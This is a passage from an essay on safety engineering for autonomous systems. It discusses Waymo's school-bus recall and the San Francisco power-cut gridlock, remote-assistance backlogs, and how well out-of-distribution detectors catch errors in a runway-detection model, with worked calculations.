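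A response can also end too soon. American drivers must wait behind a school bus while its red lights flash. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because some of its cars had stopped or begun to stop for a bus and then moved off before the lights went out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had recognised the bus and started the right response, but they lacked a sound rule for ending it. The runway company's requirement avoids this problem by forbidding the system to bring its box back during the same approach. A car can't wait at a bus indefinitely, so it needs to detect the end of the hazard as reliably as the beginning.

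A second recall in November involved a similar lapse. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A hazard can continue after a car loses sight of it or of the person managing it.

NHTSA is now examining whether the school-bus update worked. It opened a query in November 2026 covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations in question took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, The Straits Times reports. The update may still have lowered the violation rate if the fleet met many more buses, so the agency would need the number of encounters. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would let Waymo support a claim of fewer than one violation per 1,000 encounters. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week could probably meet 3,000 school buses quickly,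 but it would take much longer to encounter 3,000 flooded roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a junction with dark signals as an all-way stop, where every driver must stop and take turns. A car may also send its choice to a person at the company to confirm.

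Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. So many cars met dark signals at the same time that they sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them. In some cases the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. It eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

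To see how such a backlog builds up, suppose 20 staff can each answer two requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends 15 a minute. The staff can handle 40, so there is hardly ever a queue. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it contains 600 requests, and a car that joins it will wait 15 minutes. The problem would not show up in the yearly average, because eight hours of such power cuts a year would raise it only from 15 requests a minute to 15.04.

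The calculation assumes that waiting cars do no further harm, but a car that waits in a traffic lane can block the one behind it, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith noted that some of the robotaxis pictured that day were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as an independent case.

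Smith suggested three possible explanations before Waymo published its own. The power cut might have taken down the wireless links between cars and staff. The cars might have rejected the staff's suggestions as unsafe. Or the company might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when it received more than it could handle. Waymo's account best fits the third explanation. The other two problems could still occur in a future emergency, and adding staff would not solve either of them.

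Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help has a fallback at all. The usual industry scale requires a level 4 system to reach a safe state without a person's help, but allows a level 3 system to depend on someone to take over. If a robotaxi pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, Smith argues, level 3 may be the more accurate label. For four years he has pressed for the scale to set a minimum standard for the safe state.

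Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is reasonable, since that information helps a car interpret a dark signal. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the change could remove many of them. If the information cut the requests in the example from 60 a minute to 20, it would prevent the backlog but also remove two thirds of the human checks. To judge that trade-off, a regulator would need to know how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited and how often staff corrected them. Waymo's account includes none of these figures, and it gives the number of successful crossings, 7,000, without the number of failures.

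Waymo's broader response is to cite its safety record, which in December included more than 100 million driverless miles. The Los Angeles Times reported that the total had reached 170 million by May and that, according to Waymo's own data, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that figure is right, it is a strong argument for letting the cars operate. A stopped car is also less likely to kill someone than one that guesses how to cross a junction, so a few hours of blocked streets may be acceptable.

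But crash statistics don't count blocked streets or the ambulances they delay. Most of the miles they cover were also driven on ordinary days. Even if the fleet drove 50,000 miles during the power cut, those miles would make up 0.03% of the 170 million. The record supports a claim about average safety, and a safety case for emergencies needs separate evidence. Smith calls for planning with local officials for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and obstructed roads. He points out that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the technology.

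Baidu has had the same problem as Waymo. At least a hundred of its self-driving taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor.

The runway company has to make the same calculation. Suppose fog covers an airport and 12 aircraft withdraw their boxes and climb away within a few minutes. Each withdrawal is correct. But if the airport's other landing aid can handle 30 landings an hour, landing all 12 will take 24 minutes, and the last aircraft needs enough fuel to stay airborne until its turn. Testing one aircraft in a simulator would not reveal this delay. The company would have to limit how many aircraft rely on the runway finder at one airport, or show that the airport can handle all of them falling back at once.

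### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

All these systems responded to things they were built to detect, such as water, cones and dark signals. Out-of-distribution detection is supposed to cover the rest, but it can help only to the extent that unfamiliar images are the ones the model gets wrong.

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested shows how weak this connection can be. It was wrong on about 20% of unaltered images. The published error rates are enough to calculate how a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every altered image and no others, would perform on a test in which half the images are altered.

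| Alteration | Model's error rate on altered images | Share of all errors flagged | Share of flagged images the model had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest fog | 24% | 55% | 76% |
| Thickest fog | 29% | 59% | 71% |
| Weakest noise | 32% | 62% | 68% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| Strongest noise | 82% | 80% | 18% |

The detector is a good safeguard under strong noise. In light fog, however, it rejects half of all images, three quarters of them needlessly, and still lets through 45% of the errors. It always accepts the unaltered images and rejects the altered ones, so the error rate among accepted answers is 20% in every row, and better novelty detection could not lower it.

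Suppose instead that an imperfect monitor looks for errors directly, flagging 70% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In the light-fog test, where the model is wrong on 22% of all images, this monitor would reject 23% of the images, and the error rate among the rest would be 8.6%. It would reject fewer than half as many images as the perfect novelty detector and leave a much lower error rate.

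In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. In experiments on widely used image collections, they found that excellent scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by those scores also failed to identify the ones best at catching errors.

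They also found that monitors improved when the developers removed the model's own errors from the monitor's training data. This makes sense for a monitor that measures distance. If the runway finder misreads a few hazy training images and the monitor learns to treat those images as familiar, the monitor will accept similar ones.

There is also a case for rejecting unfamiliar images even when the model is right about them. The company had no evidence beforehand that the model would be right about an image unlike any in its tests. The safety case covers only images from inside the ODD, so rejecting a correct box in an image from outside it is consistent with the argument, even if that prevents a landing. Measuring a monitor by the errors it catches also requires correctly labelled examples of errors from the conditions in question, and the company has none for volcanic ash. A novelty detector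 can at least be set up using only familiar images.

An error monitor is also tied to one model. After retraining, the runway finder will make different mistakes, and the company will have to remeasure how many of them the monitor catches. Both kinds of monitor fail when the right answer changes but the pictures don't.

The company could run both monitors and act if either raises an alarm. If each catches 70% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 30%. Two monitors that read the same camera through the same network are likely to be closer to 30%, so the company should measure their joint miss rate instead of multiplying their individual rates. A second source of information would help more, such as the airport's visibility reading or, for a car, the radar that Tesla removed.
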